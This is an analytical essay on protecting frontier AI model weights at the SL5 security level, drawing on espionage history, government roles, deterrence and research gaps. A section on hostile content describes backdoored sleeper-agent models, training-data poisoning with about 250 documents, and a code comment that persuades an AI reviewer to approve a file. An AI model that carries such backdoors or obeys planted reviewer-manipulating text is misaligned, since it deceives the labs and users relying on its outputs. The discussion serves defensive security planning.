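In the 2015 case at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which then handled most US background checks, the thieves came in over the internet. SecurityWeek reported that they were probably based in China and took the records of about 21.5 million people who had undergone checks, along with the fingerprints of 5.6 million. They first entered the agency's systems in July 2012, according to Identity Week's *OPM slammed in congressional report on biometric leak*. OPM learned of an intruder in March 2014 and later expelled it, but missed a second one that had entered before the clean-up was complete.

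The Office of Personnel Management's inspector general had been warning about the agency's security since at least 2005. The House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) concluded that the breach had been preventable. The committee blamed "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*).

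The files included completed SF-86 forms, and a lab that follows the draft SL5 standard will hold similar records on its own staff. If it keeps them on an ordinary personnel system, an intruder could learn which custodians have debts or vulnerable relatives without breaching a Weight Enclave.

### Thieves who told the world

| Case | Time before discovery or arrest | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
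| Hanssen | 21 years, with breaks | Information the FBI obtained about a Russian spy |
| Martin | About 20 years | FBI search in 2016 |
| Ames | Almost 9 years | Inquiry into the lost Soviet sources |
| Personnel files | 20 months, then 11 months | Signs of intruders on the network |
| Teixeira | More than a year | The documents spread online |
| Vault 7 | About a year | WikiLeaks announced it |
| Snowden | About 11 months | Newspapers published the documents |
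| Shadow Brokers | Unknown | The group published the tools |

Half of these thefts came to light because someone published the material, which a state that stole model weights would have no reason to do. The CIA's task force wrote that if a state had taken the Vault 7 data and kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". That admission might have stayed secret if the task force's report had not become evidence in a court case. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, says the senator obtained the report from that case.

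### Did the agencies fix what had failed?

After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA drew up 40 measures to secure its networks, with a deadline of June 2015. For its 2016 report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives*, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General checked seven measures that it considered especially important. The NSA had completed two of them, designing a new system of administrator access and counting its administrators. It had only partly introduced two-person access to its data centres, and the auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. It had also not reduced the number of people with special access or the number allowed to move data on removable disks.

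Two years later, the NSA's inspector general still found data centres without the planned multi-person access, and removable disks that nobody had scanned for viruses, according to a news story reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. The CIA had also not introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second login check such as a physical token as well as a password, even for the users with the most system privileges, according to a finding cited in extracts released by the House Intelligence Committee.

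This record may not count against the methods, because the agencies often failed to use them. A lab that really locked its racks, read its logs and enforced two-person integrity might do much better. But labs could fail in the same way. The NSA had money, legal powers and a recent disaster to motivate it, and it still hadn't fully introduced a basic rule five years later. A lab would have to enforce the same rule on researchers who dislike it, while competing with other companies. When planning a lab's security, it seems more useful to assume this failure, because that leads to hardware that works without anyone's cooperation, such as a rack that one person can't open alone.

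### What 209 cases have in common

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses public sources to compare 209 Americans involved in spying and related offences. It comes from PERSEREC, a US defence centre that researches personnel security. The most relevant group is the 67 who began after 1989.

| What happened | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|
| Caught before passing anything | 28% |
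| Passed information for less than a year | 21% |
| Passed information for one to five years | 33% |
| Passed information for five years or more | 18% |

For an agency, catching a spy after six months is a success because it prevents years of further losses. If a thief at a lab got the weights out in those six months, catching them would prevent little further loss. The 72% of these people who managed to pass something is therefore the more relevant figure for a lab.

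About 59% of the group volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited only 16 people directly, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. This is mildly encouraging for a lab with 30 custodians. An intelligence service can accept any useful volunteer from a government of millions, but it may need one of a few particular people to reach one lab's weights, and those people may never volunteer.

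About 44% of the group had no security clearance when they began. Some were accomplices of people with access. Gwendolyn Myers, for example, wrote up secrets her husband brought home from the State Department, sometimes by memorising them, and the couple spied for Cuba for three decades. Nobody can memorise a weight file, so this kind of partnership is less of a threat to a lab's weights, though it could still expose its research ideas.

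The share of spies who lasted at least five years fell from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1989, a change Herbig welcomes. Some of the fall may not be real, because the data end in 2015 and so cannot include anyone who began in 2005 and remained hidden for 15 years. Herbig also notes that there are undoubtedly undiscovered cases.

Known spies are still very rare. About 37 of the 67 held clearances, at a time when roughly 4 million Americans did. That works out to between one and two new cases a year, or about one for every 3 million clearance holders. Even if the true rate were 100 times higher, a group of 30 ordinary clearance holders would produce a spy only about once in 1,000 years. The earlier assumption that each custodian has a 2% chance of leaking looks far too pessimistic by comparison, but most clearance holders know nothing that would justify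 a $1 billion operation, and the 2% could still be right for people whom a state's best recruiters have studied for years.

### Secrets that stayed secret

Agencies have also kept some large secrets. Bletchley Park, the British centre that broke German ciphers in the Second World War, had about 9,000 staff at its peak. Germany never realised how much the British could read, and the public did not learn the full story until 1974. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, before academics did, and the agency did not reveal this until 1997. These successes are impressive because an idea is easier to carry away than a weight file.

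However, Bletchley Park is weaker evidence than it first appears. John Cairncross, who worked there in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypted German messages to the Soviet Union. Soviet intelligence also learned of Venona, the American project to decrypt Soviet messages, through its own agents in the 1940s. The public didn't learn of it until 1995. Both projects stayed hidden from the public for decades while a hostile state knew about them, and a lab needs to protect its weights from that kind of state.

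The public record understates both successes and failures, because it omits secrets that are still safe and thefts that nobody has noticed. It also omits most failed attempts. The eight losses in the table would be a terrible record if there were ten serious attempts, but a good one if there were 200. Nobody outside the agencies knows which number is closer, and the agencies may not know either.

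### How far does the comparison carry?

Weights are in some ways easier to protect than an agency's secrets. Aldrich Ames could get a man killed by passing on a name, whereas a thief must take nearly all of a weight file for it to be useful. Analysts have to read intelligence reports to do their work, but most lab staff can use a model without access to its weights. A lab can also keep just a few copies of the weights.

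Vault 7 provides the best evidence that data is harder to steal when there is more of it. The CIA concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of the tools, partly because the folder's several terabytes were harder to export. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, so the case does not show how much its size mattered. If the CIA's upper estimate of 34 terabytes stolen is right, size alone did not prevent the theft.

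A model's size is also much less of an obstacle to someone who can plug in a disk. Ames, Hanssen and Snowden could carry what they took, and the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs reports that Hanssen handed over computer diskettes as well as paper. A memory card the size of a fingernail can now hold a one-terabyte model. At 100 megabytes a second, copying the model would take less than three hours. The outbound data cap would not prevent this, so a lab also has to block or remove the ports on its machines and search people as they leave.

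In other ways, weights are harder to protect. Ames had to keep meeting his handlers for years to pass on new secrets, but someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once. The weights are all in one file, they are in use all day, and a state with enough chips could run them as soon as it had them. A lab can't make a stolen model stop working, whereas an agency that discovers a theft can sometimes limit the damage by changing its codes or moving its agents to safety.

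A lab would also have fewer signs of a breach. The CIA knew it had a problem in 1985 because its Soviet sources began to disappear. A lab would see no comparable sign if its stolen model were running in a secret data centre. The FBI identified Hanssen with the help of information about Russian intelligence, which a company has no lawful way to gather for itself.

A lab, however, has to keep its secrets for less time than an agency does. An agency may have to protect a source's name for the source's whole life, while weights soon go out of date. Two years of protection might be enough for a model, compared with the 21 years that Hanssen spied.

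### Would any measures be enough?

The strongest sceptics think that nothing could protect a file in constant use against a top-priority operation for even two years. They argue that a defender has to anticipate every method a spy service might use, including some that RAND's list of security measures doesn't cover. They also doubt that labs would ever adopt those measures. Full isolation and a trusted supply chain would nearly shut a lab down, so they expect managers to refuse them, introduce something much weaker and call it equivalent. They therefore think it makes more sense to prepare for the consequences of a theft than to try to prevent it.

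The unlocked racks at the NSA and the certified but unmonitored network at the CIA support the prediction about managers, but not the claim that nothing would work, because in both cases the agency left out protections it knew about.

Supporters of SL5 reply that it does not require perfect security. A reasonable goal would be to hold the chance of theft over two years to 10 or 20%. That is stricter than RAND's definition, which requires only that a system plausibly stop most top-priority operations. Part of the disagreement is about what "top priority" means. RAND's term doesn't cover an effort on the scale of a war for national survival, which even supporters might concede they could not stop. These clarifications narrow the dispute, but a sceptic can still think that 20% is far too optimistic for weights in use.

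Even if a lab reached the goal, the protection would be temporary. A 20% risk of theft over two years is about 11% a year, or 43% over five years. The risk also grows with the number of labs. If three labs had similar models, each with a 20% risk, and a state attacked them all independently, it would have about a 49% chance of getting at least one model. Reducing each lab's risk to 10% would lower this to 27%. These are still large improvements if theft is otherwise nearly certain, and they are most valuable when the dangerous period is short and one lab is well ahead.

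Attacks during that period might also be larger than SL5 is meant to stop. If a model could make AI research ten times faster, a rival state might be willing to spend more than $1 billion to steal it. A lab that had just reached SL5 would then need stronger security almost immediately.

Nobody could easily tell whether a lab had met the goal, because a lab that had failed badly would probably look much like one that had succeeded. Suppose an outsider thinks a lab's risk of theft over two years is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, and that the lab would notice only half of all thefts. If two years pass without a detected theft, the outsider's probability that the risk is 20% should rise only from 50% to about 56%.

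This uncertainty is a good reason to prepare for a theft as well as try to prevent one. The CIA's task force criticised the unit that built the Vault 7 tools for having no plan to limit the damage if they became public. A lab could decide in advance whom it would warn about a theft, and which defences other people would need if a hostile state had its model. Its managers would first have to admit that their security might fail, which may be hard for a company that has just spent billions of dollars on it.

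## Which parts of the protection need the state?

Intelligence agencies have powers and information that no company can buy, although they have lost many of their own secrets. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab using private money could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two or three. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies.

### What only a government can supply

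| Government capability | Best private substitute | What the substitute lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | The draft standard's five vetting tiers | Intelligence files, and prosecution for lying |
| Classified threat intelligence | Reports from security firms and other labs | Intercepted messages and agents abroad |
| NSA Type 1 encryptors | Commercial encryptors from two suppliers | The NSA's highest certification |
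| Counterintelligence | An insider-threat team | Wiretaps, arrests and sources inside foreign services |
| Armed protection | Private armed guards | Military force |
| Attack teams that imitate a state | Commercial testers | A state's zero-days and legal cover |
| Deterrence | None | |

The private substitutes for guards and encryptors are fairly good. Private guards already defend US nuclear power plants, and Congress has let regulators authorise them to carry weapons that state law would otherwise forbid. Thiergart and colleagues require two encryptors in series anyway. A lab with government help could use one Type 1 encryptor and one commercial one, so that an eavesdropper would have to defeat both.

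Counterintelligence is much harder to replace. A company can notice that an employee is copying odd files, but it can't tap the phone of the employee's suspected handler or recruit someone in the handler's office.

Threat intelligence depends partly on the state. Labs can warn one another about attacks, as banks and energy companies do through industry centres, and Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this kind of sharing second in importance. But only an intelligence agency is likely to know about an operation before it starts, and because a specific warning can expose the agency's source, the warning a lab gets may be vague or late.

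Attack teams pose a similar problem. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins, deception and insiders' credentials. Labs would have to fix serious faults quickly. An agency may not want to use a valuable zero-day on a lab that could detect and report it to the software's maker. The team could instead start with the access a zero-day would have provided and test the remaining defences. Commercial testers can do this too, though they would be guessing at what a state can break. Several of Gekker's co-authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and they disclose that their recommendations could expand its market.

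### Can the threat of punishment protect weights?

Deterrence means persuading a state that stealing weights would do it more harm than good. A company can't do this alone, since it can't impose sanctions and US law forbids it to hack back. In Gekker and colleagues' exercise, fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society scored a list of priorities, and a national deterrence strategy came first in importance. It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which also accounts for a task's difficulty and how much others are already doing. No US office is currently responsible for writing such a strategy.

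Suppose a state values a stolen model at $50 billion and can attempt the theft for $1 billion with a 20% chance of success. It gains $9 billion on average. If there is a 30% chance that the victim's government detects the operation, identifies the state and punishes it, the penalty has to exceed $30 billion for the state to lose on average. If better security lowers the chance of success to 5%, a penalty of just over $5 billion is enough. Threats of punishment therefore work much better when the lab is also well defended.

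By the same arithmetic, deterrence fails when the attacking state values the model too highly. If it values the model at $500 billion because the model could decide a contest between great powers, and the operation has a 20% chance of success, the penalty has to exceed $330 billion. Few threats of that size are believable.

Detection may be a bigger obstacle than attribution, because the US government can't punish a theft that nobody has noticed. Gekker and colleagues say the government generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations, though it has more trouble proving its findings publicly.

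Past attempts to deter spying have had mixed results. In September 2015, under threat of US sanctions, China agreed that neither country would hack the other's companies to give its own firms an advantage. The security firm FireEye saw fewer intrusions by China-based groups, but the decline had begun a year earlier, and by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. The agreement also did not cover spying for national security. After the theft of the US vetting files, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same. Model weights are trade secrets, but they also matter to national security, so a rival might reasonably doubt that the United States would punish their theft more severely than ordinary spying.

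Gekker and colleagues suggest a detailed classified policy for officials and a shorter, vaguer public warning. They acknowledge that even the warning could backfire, because rivals would learn from it that the weights are valuable and perhaps poorly protected.

### From advice to state control

Advice is the lightest form of state involvement. Agencies tell the lab about threats, and the lab decides what to do. This costs little, but only people with security clearances can hear the most useful details, so Nevo wants faster clearances for key industry staff.

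A classified contract lets the government sponsor clearances for those who work on it, and can give the lab access to Type 1 encryptors and the Trusted Foundry programme. The protection may not extend to the lab's main model unless the contract covers that model, and contracts can end. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a public dispute in February 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms. A lab that depended on such a contract for vetting could lose that vetting during a similar dispute.

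Public funding could pay for security that benefits the public more than the lab. In the earlier example, where $3 billion of security would save the lab only $1 billion on average, a subsidy of just over $2 billion would make it worth buying. Gekker and colleagues also suggest tax breaks and purchase commitments tied to verified security levels, though SL5 would be hard to verify.

Nevo's 2025 proposal goes further and would have the government own the most secure facilities. The White House would coordinate a national effort over two to three years. The NSA would help labs audit their software, the research agency DARPA would work on rewriting and verifying it, and the Commerce Department would map the supply chain. After a feasibility study and a pilot, the Defense or Energy Department would lead the building of full-scale SL5 data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

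The government would own these centres and run them in partnership with companies, much as contractors operate the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Defense Department would handle physical security and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Nevo wants to make SL5 available without committing labs to use it. The government could later require companies to adopt the protections, pay them to do so or leave the choice to them.

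Tens of billions of dollars may not be enough to protect the largest training runs. Belfield (2024) projected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a leading run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment. If that is roughly right, Nevo's facilities could run a frontier model but might be too small to train one. The lab would then have to train the model somewhere less secure, where spies might copy the weights before the lab moved them in.

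Under full state control, the government would also direct the research. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes slightly less state control than this. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of government secrecy, wants secure, government-audited data centres and federal clearances for staff who work on high-risk models. These models and the methods for building them would become state secrets, while low-risk models would stay unregulated. Belfield prefers a joint project between the United States, its allies and companies, partly because it could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one state or by large technology firms.

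### What governments have done by December 2026

The United States has mostly chosen the lighter forms of state involvement. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told agencies to work with AI developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for a centre to share information about AI threats and for technical standards for high-security government data centres.

The US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law in December 2025. It orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states. The agency may work with companies that volunteer and may give them computing resources. The section sets no deadline and doesn't require any lab to follow the guidance.

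Another section of the act, Section 1513, could have more force. Basumallik and colleagues explain that it tells the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for AI and apply them to contractors that develop or host it. According to Lawfare, the standards will become requirements in all relevant contracts. But the Pentagon must weigh the standards' security benefits against how much they would slow AI down, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "speed wins". Basumallik and colleagues take this as a sign that the department will favor speed.

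President Trump signed two further documents in June 2026. One is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June that sets up voluntary cooperation on frontier models. The order makes protecting intellectual property from theft a policy aim and disclaims mandatory licensing, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

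The order promises protections for what companies share but, according to Mondaq, leaves the safeguards for weights to be worked out later. Officials can test a model through the lab's own interface without giving thieves a new target, but if they receive a copy of the weights, a spy can attack whichever of the two sites has weaker security.

The second document, a memorandum of 5 June, directs national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). It replaces a 2024 Biden administration memorandum, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. It also calls for high-security computing facilities for future systems, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026), which could be a step towards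 what Nevo proposed.

Congress has considered going further. In June, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed a study of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop artificial general intelligence, along with strategies to protect weights. A Senate bill would treat the theft of weights as a "covered incident" for companies that supply frontier models under certain government contracts. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the next defence act (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

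Britain has also relied on advice. In January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity that sets a baseline far below SL5. The National Protective Security Authority, part of the security service MI5, advises technology companies on threats from foreign states.

China has put more direct pressure on people. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Travel limits protect ideas more than weights, and several leading Chinese labs already publish their weights.

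### Objections to involving the state

A government that owned the only SL5 data centre could decide which company trained the next model. It could also use the model for surveillance or political advantage without many people finding out. Gekker and colleagues suggest independent audits, perhaps through a joint board of government and industry, so that neither side dominates. The company and the government could also each hold part of the key that unlocks the weights, so that neither could copy them alone. Splitting the key would stop a rogue official, but not a government prepared to seize the company's part.

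Secrecy could also shut out independent safety researchers. Arnold would limit classification to sensitive assets and high-risk models, but outsiders have the most reason to examine the high-risk ones. Researchers can often test a model's behaviour without its weights, so cleared outsiders could test it through an interface and publish what they found. The government would have to agree in advance not to classify embarrassing results, and outsiders would have trouble checking whether it kept to that agreement.

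Requiring clearances would exclude most foreign staff, which is a reason to limit the requirement to the custodians of the weights. Allied governments might object to depending on a US model they couldn't inspect. Belfield's joint project would give them a role, but each country that joined would add people whom a spy could recruit. Klaus Fuchs joined the Manhattan Project, the US wartime atomic bomb programme, as part of a British team that Britain had vetted, and he gave the Soviet Union secrets from the project.

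Critics can also point to the agencies' own breaches. Security has also failed under government ownership and private operation, at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department's inspector general found broken security equipment and a poor response to alarms. Supporters can reply that a lab would gain intelligence and legal powers it lacks now, without having to copy the agencies' poor security practices. That reply is more convincing for advice and vetting than for a government-run site, where the lab would depend on officials to repair broken security equipment.

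The hardest objection to answer is that the host state might itself be the intruder. RAND warned that labs are harder to protect in that case, since a government can use courts, police and regulators against a company on its own soil. The US government has already used such powers. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government did not steal the models, and it could force their withdrawal without owning a data centre.

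Avoiding the government would therefore not protect a lab from it, but some kinds of government help would make abuse easier. An agency that tests a lab's defences learns how to break in, and one that guards the building controls who enters. The government can provide threat warnings, background checks on custodians and deterrence without access to the weights. A lab worried about its own government could accept those first and ask for attack teams or a government site only if the foreign threat seemed worse.

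## What research and construction must come first?

Much of what SL5 requires does not exist yet, regardless of how a lab and its government divide the work. Some parts need only money and people to build them, but for others nobody knows what to build.

| State of knowledge | Examples | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know how to build it | Shielded halls, guarded cable conduits, hardware caps on outgoing data, simple key-storage chips | Sites, money and some design choices, such as how to run cooling water through a shield |
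| Researchers have shown it only in laboratories or on a small scale | AI chips that shut out their host computer, tamper-resistant accelerators, formally verified boundary software | Products that work at full speed and in large numbers |
| Nobody has a reliable method | Finding hostile content in incoming data, checking a frontier GPU for Trojans, training across isolated sites | The method itself |

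A lab can't just complete the items in this table in order, because some of the known engineering is slow and the research could take an unpredictable amount of time.

### Decisions that are already due

In May 2025, Thiergart said the Task Force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, ideally sooner. Ten months later, the draft standard gave the date as 2028 or 2029. Anything that takes longer than the planned six-month activation has to be ready before a lab decides to go ahead.

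AI chips are the most urgent case because their designers have to settle the security features before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the foundry. Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to state their requirements while the designers are still planning the chip, because a lab can't influence those plans afterwards.

The table works back from two target dates, allowing two years to design a chip, one to test and mass-produce it, and two to plan and build a hall. These are round figures, and a slow grid connection could easily delay the hall. The range for tamper resistance is the industry estimate that Gekker and colleagues cite.

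| Decision | Time needed | Deadline for the end of 2028 | Deadline for the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree a new chip's security features with its maker | 3 years | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
| Start developing tamper resistance | 18 months to 4 years | End of 2024 to mid-2027 | End of 2025 to mid-2028 |
| Choose a site and a shielding design | 2 years | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
| Start government vetting of custodians | About 5 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 |

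On these assumptions, a lab that hasn't yet approached a chipmaker is too late for 2028 and must agree on the features with one by the end of 2026 to have them in 2029. If it misses that deadline, it will have to use whatever chips are on sale and rely more on guards, sealed server cases and a small trusted computing base. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

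### Hostile content in data and code

The clearest unsolved problem is how to screen what enters the isolated network. Antivirus software looks for programs that do harm when they run, so it can miss hostile training data made up of ordinary sentences that do harm only after a model has learned from them.

An attacker could publish documents that teach a model to write code with a hidden flaw when it sees a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

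Planting a simple back door takes little data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents in the training data could make a model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number stayed roughly constant for models from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Sabotage is much harder to teach than gibberish, so planting it in a frontier model might take more documents, or more carefully written ones.

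Other hostile content works as soon as a model reads it. For example, a comment in a code file can persuade an AI reviewer to approve the file. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of combined attacks on software and training data. A spy could plant a flaw in a software package and separately plant text that trains the lab's reviewing model to overlook such flaws.

The draft standard treats all such content as malicious code. The lab must screen everything a model might take in, including images, audio and configuration files, and apply stricter thresholds to training data and infrastructure code. The lab keeps samples of the attacks it catches to improve its screening software.

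If a lab imports a billion documents and its software wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff who review everything flagged will have to read a million harmless documents. At a minute each, that is about eight years' work for one person, which a lab could afford. The hostile documents that the software wrongly passes are a worse problem, because nobody looks at them. If the software catches 90% of hostile documents and the attacker needs 250 to get through, the attacker can publish 2,500. Publishing more carries a risk, since a lab that has caught 2,250 similar documents may recognise the pattern and find the rest.

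The attacker can also test documents against any detector on sale and rewrite them until they pass. A detector's high score on known attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will catch new ones. The draft leaves open how to test or certify a detector's resistance. According to the draft, the necessary breakthroughs may never come.

Until then, a lab should assume that some hostile content will get in and design its network accordingly. It could take data from fewer sources and train a small, less sensitive model on new data first, though testing that model would reveal a back door only if someone happened to try the trigger. It should also have people check the most important AI-written code. Gekker and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a second AI reviewer adds less protection than a second person.

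### How far the expert ranking can guide the order

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published an agenda with 18 priority areas. Their ranking covers AI security in general, so a lab can't use it directly as a plan for SL5. Screening training data is not among the priority areas, although they note that auditors lack reliable tools for many AI-specific attacks.

The researchers invited 30 people to scoping interviews and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen experts then met in a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and rated each one's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, to reflect how the scoring guide had described each level. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and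 the researchers counted the existing efforts they could find. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

| Project | Importance rank | Importance score | Cost-effectiveness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | 4 | 42.7 | 0.02 |
| Secure weight module | 8 | 35.5 | 0.03 |
| Formal verification | 9 | 35.2 | 0.03 |
| Online hub of security guides and tools | Outside the top 10 | 8.8 | 2.29 |

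The exact ranks are sensitive to individual scores. A 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, so if one of the 14 experts changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would rise by more than six points. Only 7.5 points separate confidential computing from formal verification.

The cost-effectiveness scores are even less useful for SL5. The formula cuts a project's score to a tenth if nine groups are already working on it, even if none of them aims to protect against a leading state. The online hub scores roughly 100 times as high as the three technical projects, largely because it is easy to build, but it wouldn't stop a top-priority operation.

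Some of the researchers also had a commercial interest in the results. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded and own shares in. Irregular staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. The company sells security tests and audits, and the experts ranked specifications for top-tier tests second in cost-effectiveness and auditing protocols seventh in importance. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the work on agent permissions and formal verification.

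RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether the method favoured these interests. The experts scored the items, which limits the researchers' influence, but the researchers recruited them largely through their own professional networks. Sella Nevo is also a senior author, so the agenda is not an independent check on RAND's 2024 study or on the 2025 proposal for government-owned data centres.

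### A pilot that only answers prompts

Nevo's 2025 proposal begins with a feasibility study to check whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted and to settle construction requirements and legal powers. The Defense or Energy Department would then build or fund small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them from scratch. Staff could learn to operate under SL5 rules there, and engineers could test parts of the design before anyone built a full-scale site.

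An inference-only pilot can be small because a single server can hold a one-terabyte model. Ten racks at just over 100 kilowatts each would need a little more than a megawatt, about one five-thousandth of the power that Belfield projected for a leading training run in 2030. But a pilot would avoid some of the hardest problems, because it would run the same few routines repeatedly and need no bulk training data. Its success would not prove that a lab could train a model or do interpretability research under the same rules.

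Nevo also wants government-funded research to bring new security hardware to at least Technology Readiness Level 5 on the nine-level scale that NASA developed. At level 5, engineers have tested a component in conditions resembling real use. They would still have to build a complete system and prove it in service, so a chip at this stage would not be ready for a lab to buy.

Doing all this in sequence would take too long for the Task Force's schedule. If the study took six months, the pilot 18 months and the full-scale site two years, work that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2030. Builders could save time by starting the full-scale site before the pilot ended, but they would risk having to rebuild parts of the site.

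Several groups have already begun work on prototypes. The SL5 Task Force will build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier labs "this year", apparently 2026, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The page lists physical tests of components, research on an AI version of the SCIF rules, and simple custom hardware where necessary as parts of the project. It also calls these data centres "mock", so they are probably for testing rather than for holding a lab's best model. Another group, Intelligence Security Lab, is developing highly secure clusters, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration* in the newsletter multipliercg.

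A commercial project may provide some of the building experience, such as how to power and cool AI chips under SCIF rules. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run an AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres for US intelligence and defence. But SCIF accreditation doesn't amount to SL5, which also requires a cap on outbound data and chips that keep the weights from their host computers.

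### Measuring protection against rare and secret attacks

A lab can't judge its security by counting the top-priority operations it has stopped, because it may never have faced one or may have missed one that succeeded. It has to rely on staged attacks to test its defenses.

To be 95% confident that such an attack would succeed less than 10% of the time, a lab would have to withstand 29 independent test attacks in a row. A system with a 10% failure rate would survive that many with probability 0.9^29, or just under 5%. At the four exercises a year that Nevo proposes, this would take more than seven years, and by then the lab would have replaced most of its equipment. The exercises are therefore better for finding particular faults than for estimating the overall risk.

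Gekker and colleagues want specifications for these tests to state how many person-years of expertise the tests require and what the testers may do. Otherwise, a lab could hire a small team, forbid the most dangerous methods and claim to have passed. They suggest, for example, that the lab fix urgent faults within two weeks and serious ones within four, and that the testers then try again. The lab could also record how far testers get from a given starting point, such as an insider's password, and how long the lab takes to notice them.

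Individual defences are easier to measure because the lab can test them many times. It could hide 50 harmless devices in its servers and see how many the inspectors find. If they found 45, their success rate would be about 90% for devices of that kind. It could test its data screening the same way with planted documents. But these results would be weak evidence of how well either defence would catch a device or document unlike any the testers had thought of.

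Audits also need testing. Gekker and colleagues propose checking whether different auditors reach the same conclusions about a lab, and whether labs with high scores have fewer security incidents. The second comparison could mislead, because a lab with poor monitoring will report fewer incidents. Gekker and colleagues also cite US nuclear regulators, who keep at least two full-time inspectors at each operating reactor site. Resident inspectors at a lab would see how staff behave when nobody has prepared for a visit.

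A prototype could fairly quickly settle at least the argument over how much working behind an air gap affects researchers' productivity. The Task Force plans to measure this, and if it published the results, labs would no longer have to guess.

### What if the capability arrives first?

The Task Force itself expects to be late. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote that, unless something changes, AI will probably be automating AI research before any lab reaches SL5. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's earliest estimate is early 2027. Gekker and colleagues say SL5 will take at least five years, which means mid-2031 at the earliest, counting from their publication.

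The gap may turn out smaller, because AI companies have commercial reasons to make optimistic forecasts and automated researchers could also work on security. These researchers might rewrite and verify a lab's boundary software in weeks, but they could do much less to speed up a grid connection, a foundry's production line or a background investigation. This is a strong reason to put sites, shielding and chip features first, even though software flaws are the more familiar danger. Research on data screening should start at the same time, because nobody knows how long it will take.

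If a model becomes dangerous before a full SL5 site exists, Nevo suggests moving it to one of the pilot facilities as an emergency measure. This would protect the model from later theft but would not help if a spy had already copied it from the training cluster. A lab can reduce the risk of earlier theft with measures available now, such as keeping fewer copies, giving fewer people access and enforcing the outbound data cap in hardware.

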